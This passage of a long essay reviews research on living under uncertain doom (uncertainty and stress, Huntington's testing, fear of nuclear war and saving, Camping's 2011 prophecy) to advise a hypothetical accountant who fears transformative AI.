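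These results don't contradict the campus study, because Layous's students spent a month seeing friends, whereas Kennedy and Mather's sat at a computer and thought about dying. According to the review *Current Progress and Future Directions for Theory and Research on Savoring*, focusing on the end of a good experience can make people enjoy what remains or make them sad and worried, and reminders of death can make them more alert to pleasure or numb to it. These mixed effects are a reason to be careful with the Stoic exercise of treating each day as the last. Someone who finds that it makes them gloomy without changing what they do should probably stop.

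### Stress when the odds are even

The students in these experiments knew exactly when the ending would come, but the accountant has only a probability, and uncertainty can itself be stressful.

De Berker, Rutledge and colleagues (2016), in *Computations of uncertainty mediate acute stress responses in humans*, used electric shocks to study how uncertainty affects stress. On each of 320 trials, 45 volunteers saw a picture of one of two rocks and guessed whether there was a snake under it. If there was, they got a painful shock to the hand, whatever they had guessed. The chance of a snake under a given rock ranged from 10% to 90% and changed without warning every 26 to 38 trials, so the volunteers had to keep relearning the odds. They rated their stress 65 times during the experiment.

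The researchers used each person's guesses to estimate how likely that person thought a shock was. If that probability is *p*, the uncertainty about the next trial is

*p* × (1 − *p*),

which is 0.25 when *p* is 50%, and 0.09 when *p* is either 10% or 90%. Stress rose with this number, so for a given number of recent shocks it peaked when a shock seemed 50% likely. Sweating and pupil size also rose with uncertainty. In a more recent experiment, *Uncertain Drop vs. Socially Evaluated Cold Pressor*, an uncertain threat produced stronger bodily responses than a standard stress test in which people put a hand in ice-cold water while someone watches.

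The accountant puts the chance of transformative AI by 2030 at 50%, the level of uncertainty at which the volunteers were most stressed. But she wouldn't necessarily feel better if she were sure of disaster. Each volunteer's shocks stayed the same strength throughout, and the wait for each was a second or two. De Berker and colleagues don't claim that long-term stress works the same way. Someone who is certain of losing everything may be far more distressed than someone who still has hope.

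A little wishful thinking wouldn't help much either, because uncertainty peaks at 50% and changes little near there. If she talked herself from 50% to 60%, it would fall only from 0.25 to 0.24. To cut it by more than half, she would have to be almost 90% sure one way or the other, and she doesn't have the evidence for that.

Stress seemed useful in the experiment, since volunteers whose stress followed the uncertainty more closely were better at predicting the snakes. But they got new information every few seconds, whereas a person worrying at night about an AI forecast usually gets none before morning.

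People also differ in how well they tolerate uncertainty. Psychologists use questionnaires to measure *intolerance of uncertainty*, a strong tendency to find uncertainty itself distressing or threatening. De Berker and colleagues found that people who scored higher on it tended to have smaller pupils, which is surprising if their bodies react more strongly to uncertainty. But they measured the pupils of only 22 volunteers, so this is weak evidence either way.

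A better forecast may not comfort someone with high intolerance of uncertainty much, because it is still a probability. Deciding how much to save and when to review that amount might help more, since it settles at least one open question, though none of these experiments tested this.

Uncertainty may later help people savour the moment. *Be Here Now* (Gregory, Quoidbach and colleagues, 2021) used a phone app to ask 6,680 people, most of them French, how chaotic and unpredictable the world felt and whether they were savouring the moment. On scales from 0 to 100, people who found the world 10 points more unpredictable were savouring the moment about 3 points less. But an average of about four hours later, they were savouring it about 1 point more than would otherwise be expected. The study detected no such increase when the surveys were more than about eight hours apart. The analysis adjusts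 for how unpredictable the world felt at other times that day, so part of the effect may be relief after a chaotic spell.

Two experiments by the same researchers suggest that uncertainty can make people savour experiences more. In one, 397 people watched short films, and those whose film emphasised uncertainty said they intended to savour more. In the other, the researchers handed flyers to 201 people on a busy street. Those whose flyer emphasised uncertainty were more likely to stop and smell a bouquet of roses than those whose flyer emphasised order. Smelling roses takes very little effort, and the researchers didn't test whether a sense of uncertainty would also make people spend their savings.

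### What nobody had to give up

The experiments give modest support to doing sociable things sooner when they require little sacrifice. The accountant could spend the next month as if she were about to leave her city, seeing the friends she would miss and going to her favorite places. She would lose very little by doing this if 2030 turns out to be ordinary.

The experiments offer no such support for spending down savings. The "last month" students still had their savings when the month ended, and no researcher asked participants to give up a pension. A six-week study can show whether people enjoy themselves, but not whether they regret it at 65.

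It is also unclear how long the benefit would last. The accountant would have to keep this up for about four years, and if people can get used to a beautiful campus, they can probably get used to the thought that this month is their last. The students could stop pretending whenever they liked, unlike someone who learns from a genetic test that they will probably die young.

Emergency work involves a different kind of time pressure. Layous and colleagues note that having too little time to achieve a goal can increase stress and drain mental energy. The students had nothing they needed to finish before their imaginary move. Their enjoyment of that month is therefore no reason to think that a campaigner who believes she has until 2030 to prevent a catastrophe will enjoy her four years.

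## People who learn that their lives may be short

Someone whose mother has Huntington's disease has a 50% chance of having inherited it. Almost everyone who carries the faulty gene falls ill, usually between the ages of 30 and 50. They gradually lose control of their movements, their thinking deteriorates, and they die some 10 to 20 years after the first symptoms. There is no cure. Since 1993, people have been able to find out from a blood test whether they carry the gene.

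These families are more informative than students who imagine leaving campus, because the danger they face is real and lasts for years. People at risk have to make decisions about degrees, pensions and having children at about the accountant's age. They inherit the gene or not by chance, and those who take the test move from even odds to near certainty, so researchers can compare their lives before and after the result.

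### Bad news and no news

Before 1993, laboratories could only estimate a person's risk of Huntington's disease by tracing genetic markers through the family. *The Psychological Consequences of Predictive Testing for Huntington's Disease* (Wiggins, Whyte and colleagues, 1992) followed 135 people in Canada's testing programme. The test showed 37 of them that their risk was higher than they had thought and 58 that it was lower, and left the other 40 with the same risk as before. Everyone received counselling before and after the test. The researchers measured distress, depression and well-being before the test, then again 7 to 10 days, six months and twelve months after the results.

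People with good news were less distressed than before at every follow-up. Those with bad news, who now expected to develop a fatal disease, showed no significant change from their starting scores at any follow-up, and their distress and depression declined slightly over the year. The group whose risk hadn't changed reported lower well-being than before at every follow-up, and after a year they were more depressed than either of the other groups.

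Bad news therefore proved easier to live with than continued doubt, at least for people who had asked for an answer. That fits the laboratory finding that stress peaks when the odds are even. But the study didn't randomly assign people to remain in doubt. Someone who applies for a test can remain in doubt because the family's samples are inconclusive or because they change their mind about going ahead. They might be disappointed, or might have been struggling more to begin with. The study also can't show that doubt is as hard on people who never sought a test.

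A bad result also leaves much uncertainty. *Psychological interventions for individuals affected by Huntington’s disease* attributes distress in people at risk both to not knowing whether they have the gene and to waiting for the illness to start. Someone who tests positive knows they have the gene but may still wait twenty years to become ill.

### The people who dropped out

*The Psychological Impact of Predictive Genetic Testing for Huntington's Disease* (Crozier, Robertson and Dale, 2014) reviewed eight studies of the newer, definitive test. It concluded that the test's psychological impact didn't depend on the result. Three of the studies, one of which followed people for up to ten years, found no significant difference between carriers and non-carriers.

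That conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. Most of the studies were too small, with between a 28% and a 68% chance of detecting a moderate difference between the groups. Some still found a difference. A French study found more depression and hopelessness among carriers, though it had no scores from before the test. A Swedish study that had earlier scores found that carriers were more depressed two years later. Another Swedish study reported elevated levels of suicidal thoughts or behaviour in both carriers and non-carriers.

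The studies also lost participants, from 5% over two years to 69% over ten. Only one of the eight, a Dutch study by Timman and colleagues, checked who had left. It found that carriers who dropped out had been more hopeless than those who stayed, had more intrusive thoughts about the disease, tried harder to avoid thinking about it, and had lower well-being. Averages from the people who remain therefore make bad news look easier to bear than it is. Even among those who stayed, carriers' hopelessness rose straight after the result before returning to its earlier level within a year, and their avoidance rose again between one and three years.

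People who take the test are unusual too. Before it existed, 56–81% of people at risk said they wanted it, but at most about 20% took it once it was available. Clinics turn away applicants who seem unprepared, and Crozier and colleagues cite research suggesting that those who decline are more pessimistic about themselves and their future. The harm can also affect people who weren't tested. *Psychosocial Impacts of Huntington's Disease on Individuals, Relatives and Family Systems* notes that partners have reported more distress and hopelessness after a test.

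Interviews give a more hopeful picture than the questionnaires, though they can't show how common the good outcomes are. According to NR Times' *Study sheds light on emotional toll of genetic testing for Huntington’s* (2026), a synthesis of eight interview-based studies found that people felt trapped in fear and grief before the test, and that many regained a sense of control afterwards. In earlier research, some carriers appreciated life more and felt closer to their families, but others regretted finding out.

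Good news can also be difficult. Crozier and colleagues cite a study in which up to 10% of non-carriers had psychological difficulties, which its researchers attributed to expecting too much from a favourable result. Other possible causes include guilt towards a brother or sister who has the gene, and regret about choices made while expecting to fall ill. Someone who skipped university because they expected to be ill at 40, and learns at 35 that they won't be, has still missed the chance to go when they were young. Anyone who spends down their savings because they expect transformative AI soon risks a similar regret.

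### How people live at even odds

Most people at risk of Huntington's disease don't take the genetic test for it. *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey) used a study of 1,001 Americans and Canadians who had a close relative with the disease and hadn't been tested when they joined. Over ten years, only about 7% of those who were uncertain of their status took the test, and about 5% took it before showing any signs of the disease. The laboratory fee was only $200–300.

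Doctors examined the participants regularly but didn't share their conclusions. People with few or no signs put their chance of carrying the gene at about 40%, fairly close to the true figure. But as the true chance rose towards 100%, participants' average estimate rose only to just over 50%. Among untested people whose symptoms made the doctor at least 99% sure they had the disease, 11% said there was no chance they had it. The disease can impair thinking, but people with mild symptoms also didn't raise their estimates much, so confusion is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

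The researchers also asked about events in the past year, and compared people who were sure they carried the gene with people who were sure they didn't. Five of the eight events differed:

| Event in the past year | Average for everyone | Extra among people sure they carry the gene |
|---|---|---|
| Major financial change | 38.5% | 16 points |
| Change in recreation | 18.7% | 12 points |
| Retirement | 1.4% | 5.5 points |
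| Divorce, if married | 1.7% | 4.5 points |
| Pregnancy (self or partner), if under 40 | 10.9% | 14 points |

Some of these changes look like plans carried out early. A carrier who retires at 45 has free time in healthy years they would otherwise have spent working, and one who wants children may have them sooner. But the pregnancy figure comes from a very small sample, and a "major financial change" could be anything from paying off a mortgage to running up debts.

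People who didn't know whether they had the gene behaved almost exactly like people who knew they were healthy. If they had adjusted their lives in proportion to the risk, those at even odds would have fallen about halfway between people who knew they were healthy and people who knew they had the gene. Even those whose symptoms implied at least a 90% chance of having the gene mostly behaved like the healthy group, though somewhat more of them retired.

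Oster and colleagues explain this with Brunnermeier and Parker's theory that hopeful beliefs bring happiness in advance, since a test takes away the option of hoping. In one of their illustrations, a person does best to live as if healthy until the chance of carrying the gene reaches 92%. On the same numbers, someone at even odds would gain so little from the test that a modest fee or an inconvenient appointment could put them off. The model can also explain why people get tested once they are nearly sure. In another group of patients, 75% of those who noticed symptoms before being tested went on to have the test.

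The model assumes that people who avoid the test are doing what is best for them, so it can't be evidence that they are. The paper compares what people believed and did, not how happy they were. Ordinary planning could be sensible at a 50% risk, because someone who turns out to be healthy will need a career and a pension, but at 99% it may mean spending the last good years working.

Some doctors still think that people's reluctance to be tested deserves respect. In Georgetown University Medical Center's *Why Adults at Risk for Huntington's Disease Choose Not to Learn*, the psychiatrist Karen Anderson warns that drug trials that require a genetic test may lead people to get tested when it isn't in their interest. The same concern applies to pressing AI forecasts on a friend who is coping well without them, unless the friend is about to make a decision that depends on them.

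### Less schooling, more insurance

Learning that their lives may be short changes how much people invest in themselves. *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) compared people who had the same initial risk of Huntington disease but later learned either that they carried the mutation or that they did not. Carriers completed less education and job training, and the two groups also looked after their health differently. The researchers estimated that a 1% fall in life expectancy reduces college attendance by about 1%.

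The accountant can use that estimate as a rough check on her own plans. Suppose she would normally live to 82, and now sees a 10% chance that AI kills her at 34. Her life expectancy falls to about 77, a drop of 6%. If people respond as they did in the study, and 50 out of 100 people like her would have enrolled on the master's degree, about 47 still would. The risk of extinction is therefore a poor reason for her to give up the degree, and the possibility that AI might do the job it qualifies her for is a much better one. The estimate may even be too high, since some carriers may have left education because early Huntington's symptoms made studying harder.

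Carriers also prepare for the illness they expect. Oster, Shoulson and colleagues (2009) found in *Genetic Adverse Selection* that carriers were up to five times as likely as the general population to own long-term care insurance. They spend less on a distant future they are unlikely to see, but more on the years of illness before it. A person who spent all their savings on hearing the news would have nothing left to pay for those years.

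### Cancer and treatment for fear

Research on inherited cancer risk shows a similar pattern. Women with a harmful mutation in a BRCA gene have a very high lifetime risk of breast and ovarian cancer. In studies that Oster and colleagues cite, people got more cancer screening after a positive test but didn't change their habits after a negative one, which suggests that they had already been behaving like non-carriers. Untested women had their ovaries removed about as often as women who tested negative, and much less often than women who tested positive. Oster and colleagues consider this evidence far from conclusive, partly because screening and surgery can change the outcome, whereas nothing does for Huntington's.

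Cancer survivors often live for years without knowing whether the cancer will return, and therapy can reduce their fear even while they remain uncertain. In *Randomized Trial of ConquerFear* (2017), Butow and colleagues randomly assigned 222 survivors with a strong fear of recurrence to five sessions of therapy or to relaxation training. The therapy taught them to move their attention away from worries, check for symptoms sensibly and pursue goals they cared about. Fear fell further in the therapy group than in the relaxation group, and the difference remained six months later. Rodin and colleagues' *Managing Cancer and Living Meaningfully* (2018) followed 305 people with advanced cancer, who received either usual care alone or usual care plus a few therapy sessions about relationships, meaning and mortality. Those who had the sessions were somewhat less depressed three and six months later.

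Neither therapy required anyone to believe they would survive. The accountant could try the same approach by checking forecasts less often and spending the time on something she values, though the trials did not test either therapy on people who feared AI.

### How far the comparison holds

The 50% risk in a Huntington's family follows from how the gene is inherited, but the accountant's 50% is a judgement that well-informed people dispute and that she may revise next month. Her 50% is also the chance of transformative AI. She puts the chance of extinction at only 10%.

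She can't take a test, either. The people in Wiggins's study who felt better after bad news had received real information, and she can't get that by deciding that doom is certain.

Each year without symptoms lowers the chance that someone at risk of Huntington's carries the gene, from about 49% in their late twenties to 24% in their late forties and 4% in their late fifties. If nothing dramatic has happened with AI by 2028, the accountant can't similarly assume that the danger is fading, because AI may have become more capable.

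Patients also get more help. Everyone in the Canadian programme had counselling, so the results show how people cope with bad news when they have support. A carrier's relatives and doctors know the disease is real, and many carriers have watched a parent go through it. But the accountant's friends may think she has been reading too much science fiction, which is what colleagues thought of the miserable PhD student in Tobes's memoir.

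Unlike a carrier, someone who fears extinction from AI faces the same danger as everyone else. She has no reason to envy a healthy sister, and if her friends share her fears, they can plan together. But a carrier can save money for a spouse or child who will outlive them, whereas extinction would kill her heirs too.

AI might also turn out well, whereas a carrier can hope only for a treatment. Someone who expects to die at 60 may reasonably worry less about their health at 80, but the accountant would be wrong to copy them, since she may well live to 80.

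The comparison with carriers is least useful for emergency work. Nothing a carrier does will change their genes, so they can stop looking for a way out and get used to the news. A campaigner who thinks the outcome is still open has a reason to keep struggling, and may find it much harder to become as calm as many carriers were a year after their test.

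## Fear of nuclear war, mental health and saving

Nuclear war resembles what the accountant fears more than Huntington's disease does, because it threatens everyone at once and people can campaign to prevent it. Hundreds of millions of people have lived with the threat for decades, so psychologists have had time to study whether dreading it makes people ill, and economists whether it stops them saving.

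### Finnish teenagers before the Gulf War

In most studies of this fear, people are surveyed only once. For *Fear of nuclear war increases the risk of common mental disorders* (2004), Poikolainen, Aalto-Setälä and colleagues surveyed the same people again after about five years, and knew of no earlier study that had done so. In the six weeks before the Gulf War began in January 1991, pupils at ten Finnish high schools filled in a questionnaire in class, which included a question on how often they had feared nuclear war in the past four weeks. In 1995 the researchers sent a standard screening test for anxiety, depression and similar problems to those who had agreed to a follow-up. They excluded anyone who had used mental health services by 1991 and analysed the remaining 626.

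| Fear of nuclear war in the past four weeks | People | High score on the 1995 test | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 262 | 24% | 1 |
| Less than once a week | 223 | 32% | 1.35 |
| Once a week or more | 141 | 42% | 2.01 |

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so doubling the odds is not the same as doubling the risk. Here the most fearful group was about 1.7 times as likely as the "never" group to have a high score. The abstract gives the last odds ratio as 2.05 instead of 2.01, but this difference is small compared with the margin of error, which runs from 1.26 to 3.21. The odds ratio of 1.35 for occasional fear could easily be due to chance.

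Anxious teenagers may worry about everything, including war, and then grow into anxious adults. To allow for this, the researchers had also measured *trait anxiety*, a person's general tendency to feel anxious, in the first questionnaire. The adjusted figures in effect compare teenagers with similar trait anxiety and habits of coping with stress. The adjustment lowered the odds ratio for weekly fear only slightly, from 2.27 to 2.01. Trait anxiety was a stronger predictor, and the most anxious group had about four and a half times the odds of the least anxious.

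The adjustment could be wrong in either direction. A questionnaire measures anxiety imperfectly, so some of the effect of trait anxiety may still look like an effect of fearing war. But if fear of war made some teenagers more anxious in general, adjusting for trait anxiety hides part of the harm that fear did. Poikolainen and colleagues argue that other causes can't matter much because the adjustment changed the result so little, but this applies only to causes similar to the ones they measured. They didn't measure, for example, whether a pupil had a depressed parent. They also didn't give the 1995 test in 1990, so some pupils may already have been unwell in 1990 without seeking help.

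Only 47% of the pupils agreed to give their names for the follow-up, and 92% of those who could be followed up replied. The other pupils had filled in the first questionnaire anonymously, and their answers were much like those of the named pupils, except that they had slightly fewer physical symptoms. The low consent rate is therefore less worrying than it seems, although nobody knows how the anonymous pupils were doing by 1995.

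By then the Gulf War was over and the Soviet Union no longer existed, yet the teenagers who had been most afraid were still doing worse. The researchers leave open whether the fear did lasting damage or was a sign that these teenagers were vulnerable anyway. Either possibility is a reason for someone who dreads AI every week to take the dread seriously, but only the first implies that dreading it less would protect her.

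### Germany and the Czech Republic in 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 revived fear of nuclear war. Three weeks later, *Fear of war and mental health in Germany* (Hajek, Kretzler and König, 2022) surveyed 3,091 adults, who rated their fear on a five-point scale from "not at all worried" to "extremely worried". Each step up the scale was associated with 1.25 times the odds of probable depression for fear of a conventional war and 1.22 times for fear of a nuclear war. For probable anxiety, the figures were 1.66 and 1.54.

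These numbers look smaller than the Finnish ones partly because each covers only one step up the worry scale. If each step multiplies the odds by the same factor, an extremely worried person has about 2.2 times the odds of probable depression and between five and six times the odds of probable anxiety, compared with someone who isn't worried about nuclear war at all.

The survey can't show which came first, and Hajek and colleagues acknowledge that depression and anxiety could make people more afraid of war. When they also adjusted for anxiety about the coronavirus, the odds ratio for nuclear war and depression fell from 1.22 to 1.14. That removes about a third of the association on the logarithmic scale such models use, though they call the reduction slight. A good part of the link with depression may therefore reflect a tendency to worry about whatever is in the news. The link with anxiety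 weakened less.

*Nuclear Anxiety Amid the Russian-Ukrainian War 2022 (RUW-22)* (Riad, Drobov and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 591 students in the Czech Republic in March and April 2022. Around 42% said they often felt depressed at the possibility of nuclear war, and those who did tended to score higher on tests of anxiety and depression (correlations of 0.38 and 0.27). The researchers recruited through social media and student unions, and worried students may have been more likely to take part, so 42% is a poor guide to students in general.

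The Czech study also asked what students had done about the danger in the past four weeks. About 24% had looked up advice on protection against nuclear accidents, and 19% had looked for the nearest bomb shelter. Only 9% had stockpiled food, fuel or other essentials, and 2% had bought iodine tablets. Many more students felt afraid than took any costly precaution. The stockpilers, about 50 people, scored an average of 11 on the 21-point anxiety scale, against 7.6 for everyone else. Anxiety probably led some of them to stockpile, so the difference doesn't show that stockpiling made them anxious, but it does suggest that preparing hadn't made them calm.

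Students who followed the war news every couple of hours also scored 11 for anxiety, compared with 6.5 for those who didn't follow it. Worry may make people check the news, so this is only weak support for checking AI forecasts less often.

### Worry without illness

Fear of a real danger isn't necessarily a symptom of a mental health problem. In *Old and new paradigms* (1989), a paper on how young people respond to the nuclear threat, Tizard argued that worrying about nuclear war is related to positive aspects of mental health. Poikolainen and colleagues, who cite this argument, found a clearly raised risk only among teenagers who were afraid at least once a week, which is compatible with it. A teenager who thinks about nuclear war now and then may just read newspapers and care about other people. A study of university students by Boehnke and Schwartz (1997), cited by Hajek and colleagues,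 offers some support for this. Students who feared war tended to have higher trait anxiety, but their fear was unrelated to a general measure of mental health.

Most adults worried very little about nuclear war during the Cold War. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 studies going back to 1945, mainly of Americans. The typical adult thought a nuclear war fairly unlikely within ten years but didn't expect to survive one. People in Pittsburgh put the chance of nuclear war in their lifetime at one in three on average. Most people did nothing about the threat beyond telling pollsters they wanted both sides to freeze their arsenals.

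Fiske compares people who rarely worry about nuclear war to a friend with a one-in-three chance of dying of cancer, who rarely thinks about it and lives normally. Some people call the friend brave and others say she is in denial. People disagree in the same way about those at risk of Huntington's disease who live as if they were healthy. Low reported worry doesn't show which view is right, because someone who has come to terms with a danger and someone who avoids thinking about it can give a pollster the same answer.

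Some people did think the danger should change how they lived. Fiske describes preliminary research by Hamilton and colleagues that sorted people by their attitude to the threat. "Hedonists" believed the prospect of nuclear war justified immediate gratification. They thought war was likely and said the threat affected them a lot, but reported only moderate worry and anxiety. "Altruistic fatalists" thought war was quite possible and that nobody could prevent it. They therefore believed they should work for the good of humanity in the meantime, and they reported low anxiety. "Disarmists" thought about nuclear war the most and were the most anxious.

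These findings don't show that the accountant would be happier as a hedonist or a fatalist than as a campaigner, because relaxed people may be drawn to hedonism and anxious people to disarmament. The categories also describe beliefs rather than behavior, so someone classed as a hedonist might still have paid regularly into a pension. And people with moderate anxiety aren't necessarily functioning well. The altruistic fatalists are the most interesting group because they combined a bleak forecast with useful work and little distress. They may have been calm because they had given up hope of preventing the war, and giving up that hope is a serious drawback if prevention is possible.

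### Whether campaigning eases the fear

Campaigning may have made supporters of disarmament anxious, or anxiety may have led them to support it. The same problem arises with climate activism. Activism could ease fear by giving people company and something to do, or deepen it by exposing them to more bad news. Comparing activists with other people can't separate these effects from the greater tendency of worried people to join.

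Recent climate research may help explain why equally concerned people can differ so much in how distressed they are. *Existential anxiety, psychological flexibility, and deep resilience to climate crises* (Weems, Poleacovsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 771 people that measured *psychological inflexibility*, a tendency to let negative emotions and rigid beliefs, rather than values, govern one's behaviour. Concern about the climate was associated with more distress in people who were more inflexible. The study did not test whether joining a campaign makes people feel better or worse.

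Weems and colleagues don't think anxiety about existence is good or bad in itself. In a study of 325 adolescents who had lived through hurricanes near New Orleans, two-thirds had concerns about death. Those with more anxiety about existence also tended to have more symptoms of trauma and depression, especially if the hurricanes had affected them badly. Weems and colleagues recommend the approach of acceptance and commitment therapy, in which "acceptance" means allowing unpleasant thoughts to be there, not planning as if they were true. The therapist tries to give the thought that the world may end less control over what the person does, so that they can pursue goals they care about, but doesn't try to get rid of the thought.

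If this is right, the accountant's reasons for campaigning and the way she does it may matter more than whether she campaigns. She might campaign on Tuesdays because she cares about the outcome, and go to a friend's birthday on Wednesday. Or she might campaign because she panics whenever she stops, and a cancelled meeting would ruin her week. The second pattern seems likely to cause distress, but researchers would need to follow people from before they join a campaign to find out whether the first helps them.

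### Did frightened people save less?

The health studies mostly measure fear of war, which is different from acting as if war is coming. Economists have studied one such action. People who expect to die before they can spend their savings should save less, as in the planning model. Slemrod (1986), in *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, tested this on the post-war United States. He measured the threat by how much the press wrote about nuclear war and by the Doomsday Clock, which the editors of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* set closer to midnight when they think catastrophe is more likely. In every test, Americans saved substantially less when the threat seemed greater.

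Slemrod rightly didn't regard this as conclusive. The economy changed in many other ways over those decades, and a clock set by a magazine's editors may not reflect what savers were thinking.

Slemrod (1988), in *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, compared 20 rich countries between 1981 and 1984. Gallup had asked people in each country to rate, from 0 to 10, the chance of a world war in the next ten years. Slemrod compared the share who put it at 50% or more with net private saving as a percentage of income. Americans were the most fearful, at 54.5%, and saved only 9.6%. In Japan, 38% were that fearful and the saving rate was 19.3%. But only about 30% of Swedes were that fearful, and Sweden saved even less than the United States, at 9.5%.

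Before adjusting for other factors, the saving rate was about 2.5 percentage points lower in countries where the share of people who thought war likely was 10 points higher. After Slemrod adjusted for income growth, the age of the population, public pensions and how many older men worked, the difference grew to 4.1 points.

That is a lot to estimate from 20 countries. The result also depends on giving bigger countries more weight. When Slemrod counted every country equally, the estimate fell to 2.2 points with a standard error of 2.0, so chance could easily explain it. Weighting is defensible, since otherwise Luxembourg, with an extraordinary saving rate of 34.5%, counts as much as the United States. Leaving out the United States made little difference to the weighted result. "World war" may also mean different things in different languages. Most Americans took it to mean nuclear war, but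 people elsewhere may have imagined something they could survive.

The size of the effect is hard to believe. Suppose the extra 10% of people who think war is likely earn average incomes, and only they change their behaviour. To lower the national saving rate by 4.1 points, each would have to cut their saving by an amount equal to 41% of their income. Few people save nearly that much, so most would have to borrow heavily or sell what they own. The estimate makes more sense if a rise in the number of very fearful people means that everyone else has become more fearful too, but it is still very large.

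Between the end of 1983 and 1989, the share of Americans who put the chance of world war at 50% or more fell from 52% to 29%. If Slemrod's estimate also applied to changes over time, the household saving rate should have risen by more than nine percentage points. Instead, it was lower at the end of the decade. Other changes in the economy may have masked some effect of fear, but they are unlikely to have hidden one that large.

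Even a solid difference between countries wouldn't show that the frightened people were the ones saving less, so researchers need to question individuals. Russett and Slemrod (1992), in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, used American telephone surveys from April and October 1990. People who thought nuclear war was more likely were less likely to save and more likely to be running their savings down. They also planned to save less relative to what they were already saving. These findings held after the researchers adjusted for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics.

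This is the best evidence of the three because it links people's expectations to their own money. An earlier study by Russett and Lackey found the same contrast between national and individual data. According to Slemrod, it found no consistent link between fear and saving across several advanced countries, but among Americans who saved at all, the more fearful saved less. A survey still can't prove that fear was the cause. People whose finances are going badly may become gloomy about the world, and survey questions can't fully measure gloominess.

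Russett (1994), in *Did Americans Expectations of Nuclear-War Reduce Their Savings*, later re-examined the American data with a new series of survey results and a measure of expert opinion from the *Bulletin*. Expecting war was associated with significantly lower saving in "much of" the period from 1948 to 1993, but not all of it. Since Russett had worked on the hypothesis for years, this result is less convincing than the same result from a sceptic would be.

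Together, these studies make it fairly likely that some people saved less because they expected a nuclear war, though probably by much less than the comparison between countries implies. They don't show whether saving less was good for anyone. In their data, an accountant who calmly moves a tenth of her pension contributions into holidays looks the same as one who shops all night because she is terrified. The health studies measured fear but not whether people acted on it, so a Finnish teenager who feared war every day might still have been studying hard for university.

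### Ellsberg's pension

There is a story that the nuclear strategists at RAND, a think tank with close ties to the Pentagon, didn't pay into their pensions because they expected a nuclear war. This is true of at least one of them, Daniel Ellsberg, who joined RAND in the late 1950s and later leaked the Pentagon Papers. According to a review of his memoir in Slate (2017), he was 27 and didn't sign up for the generous retirement plan because he thought he would die in a nuclear war long before it paid out. A magazine profile on the history site Bunk gives the same account.

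Both versions rely on Ellsberg's recollection some six decades later. Neither mentions a colleague who did the same, though his colleagues do appear as people who believed they were working to save the world. The story describes one young man's decision, so it is weak evidence about how nuclear experts behaved, at RAND or elsewhere.

Ellsberg lived to 92. He seems to have thrived on the work, since he loved RAND and wrote of the "enlivening burden" of knowing more about the danger than the generals did. But he decided how hard to work on preventing a war separately from whether to prepare in case it never came, so he could have joined the pension plan and still worked 70 hours a week.

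## What happened to people who acted on a dated end of the world

Ellsberg expected a nuclear war but had no date for it. Other people have prepared for the world to end on a particular day, and then had to live with the loss of what they had given up. Their cases help to measure the harm done by misplaced urgency, but a preacher's calculations from Bible verses are not evidence about whether forecasts about AI are right.

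### Five dollars now or $500 after the end

Harold Camping was a preacher and retired civil engineer who ran Family Radio, a large American Christian network. He announced that on 21 May 2011, 7,000 years after Noah's flood, earthquakes would devastate the world and God would lift true believers to heaven. Everyone else would suffer until 21 October, when God would destroy the universe. Under this prediction, money would be useless to everyone after 21 May.

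That gave economists a way to test whether his followers really believed him. Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012), in *The Economics of Faith*, recruited people outside Camping's Bible study in California on 8 and 15 May. For comparison, they recruited Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect Christ to return soon but hold that nobody can know the date. After the researchers excluded two people who weren't followers and a mother and daughter who had discussed the task, they had 23 Camping followers and 29 Adventists.

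Each person saw 50 sums of money, from $1 to $500, and circled every one they would rather have in four weeks than $5 today. The researchers tossed coins to decide whether the choices would count and, if so, drew one of the 50 sums at random. Anyone who had circled that sum received a cheque for it, dated four weeks ahead. Everyone else received a $5 cheque straight away. People do best under these rules by answering honestly, because circling a sum affects only whether they accept it, not how big it is.

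The typical Adventist was willing to give up $5 now for $7 later. All but one of the Camping followers preferred $5 now to any later amount offered, and the remaining follower would wait only for at least $200.

To turn this into a probability, Augenblick and colleagues assumed that both groups disliked waiting equally. The Adventists' $7 implies that a dollar in four weeks is worth about 71 cents today. If a follower is only just indifferent between $5 now and $500 later, and *p* is the chance they give to the world carrying on, then

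5 = 0.71 × *p* × 500,

which makes *p* about 1.4%. The followers were therefore at least 98.6% sure of the prophecy.

The followers chose in private, so they weren't showing off to each other, but the stakes were low. If the choice counted, refusing every later sum cost a follower about $74 on average. The chance of it counting was 50% for some followers and 6% for others, so the expected cost was about $37 for the first group and less than $5 for the second. Both groups were equally unwilling to take the later sums, although groups of about a dozen are too small to show much.

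The choice may have reflected loyalty as well as how likely people thought the end was. A reporter asked a dozen followers what they would do if nothing happened, and all of them said that even considering it would offend God, according to KUNC's *Is The End Nigh?* (2011). Circling $500 would have meant considering that possibility. Augenblick and colleagues use a similar idea in their model, where God saves only people whose faith is complete. Being 60% sure is not enough for salvation, so people in the model have no reason to hedge. They either believe fully and save no money, or keep their doubts and save as usual.

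The Adventists, on average, gave about a 40% chance to Judgment Day coming in their lifetimes, yet they made ordinary choices about money. Those choices covered only four weeks, so they can't show that people can expect the end without harm as long as they don't set a date. If someone spreads a 40% risk evenly over 40 years, the risk in any four weeks is about 0.1%, which should raise the sum they ask for to wait by less than a cent. The experiment doesn't show whether the Adventists were saving for old age.

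### What the followers lost

For some followers, believing was a relief. Brian Haubert, a 33-year-old actuary, told KUNC that he had stopped thinking about retirement, no longer worried about losing his job and felt "more carefree". A psychologist who tested him that week might have found him healthier than many of his colleagues. His friend Kevin Brown was worse off, crying one minute and elated the next, because his wife and children didn't believe and he thought God might leave them behind.

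Adrienne Martinez, 27, had given up her plan to go to medical school. She and her husband had quit their jobs in New York a year earlier to spend their remaining time with their small daughter. They had budgeted for their money to run out on 21 May, and their second child was due in June. A year at home with a toddler is worth having whether or not the world ends, so they were partly bringing forward something worthwhile, but they funded it by spending down their savings. They gave the interview before 21 May, so it doesn't show how they managed with a new baby and no savings.

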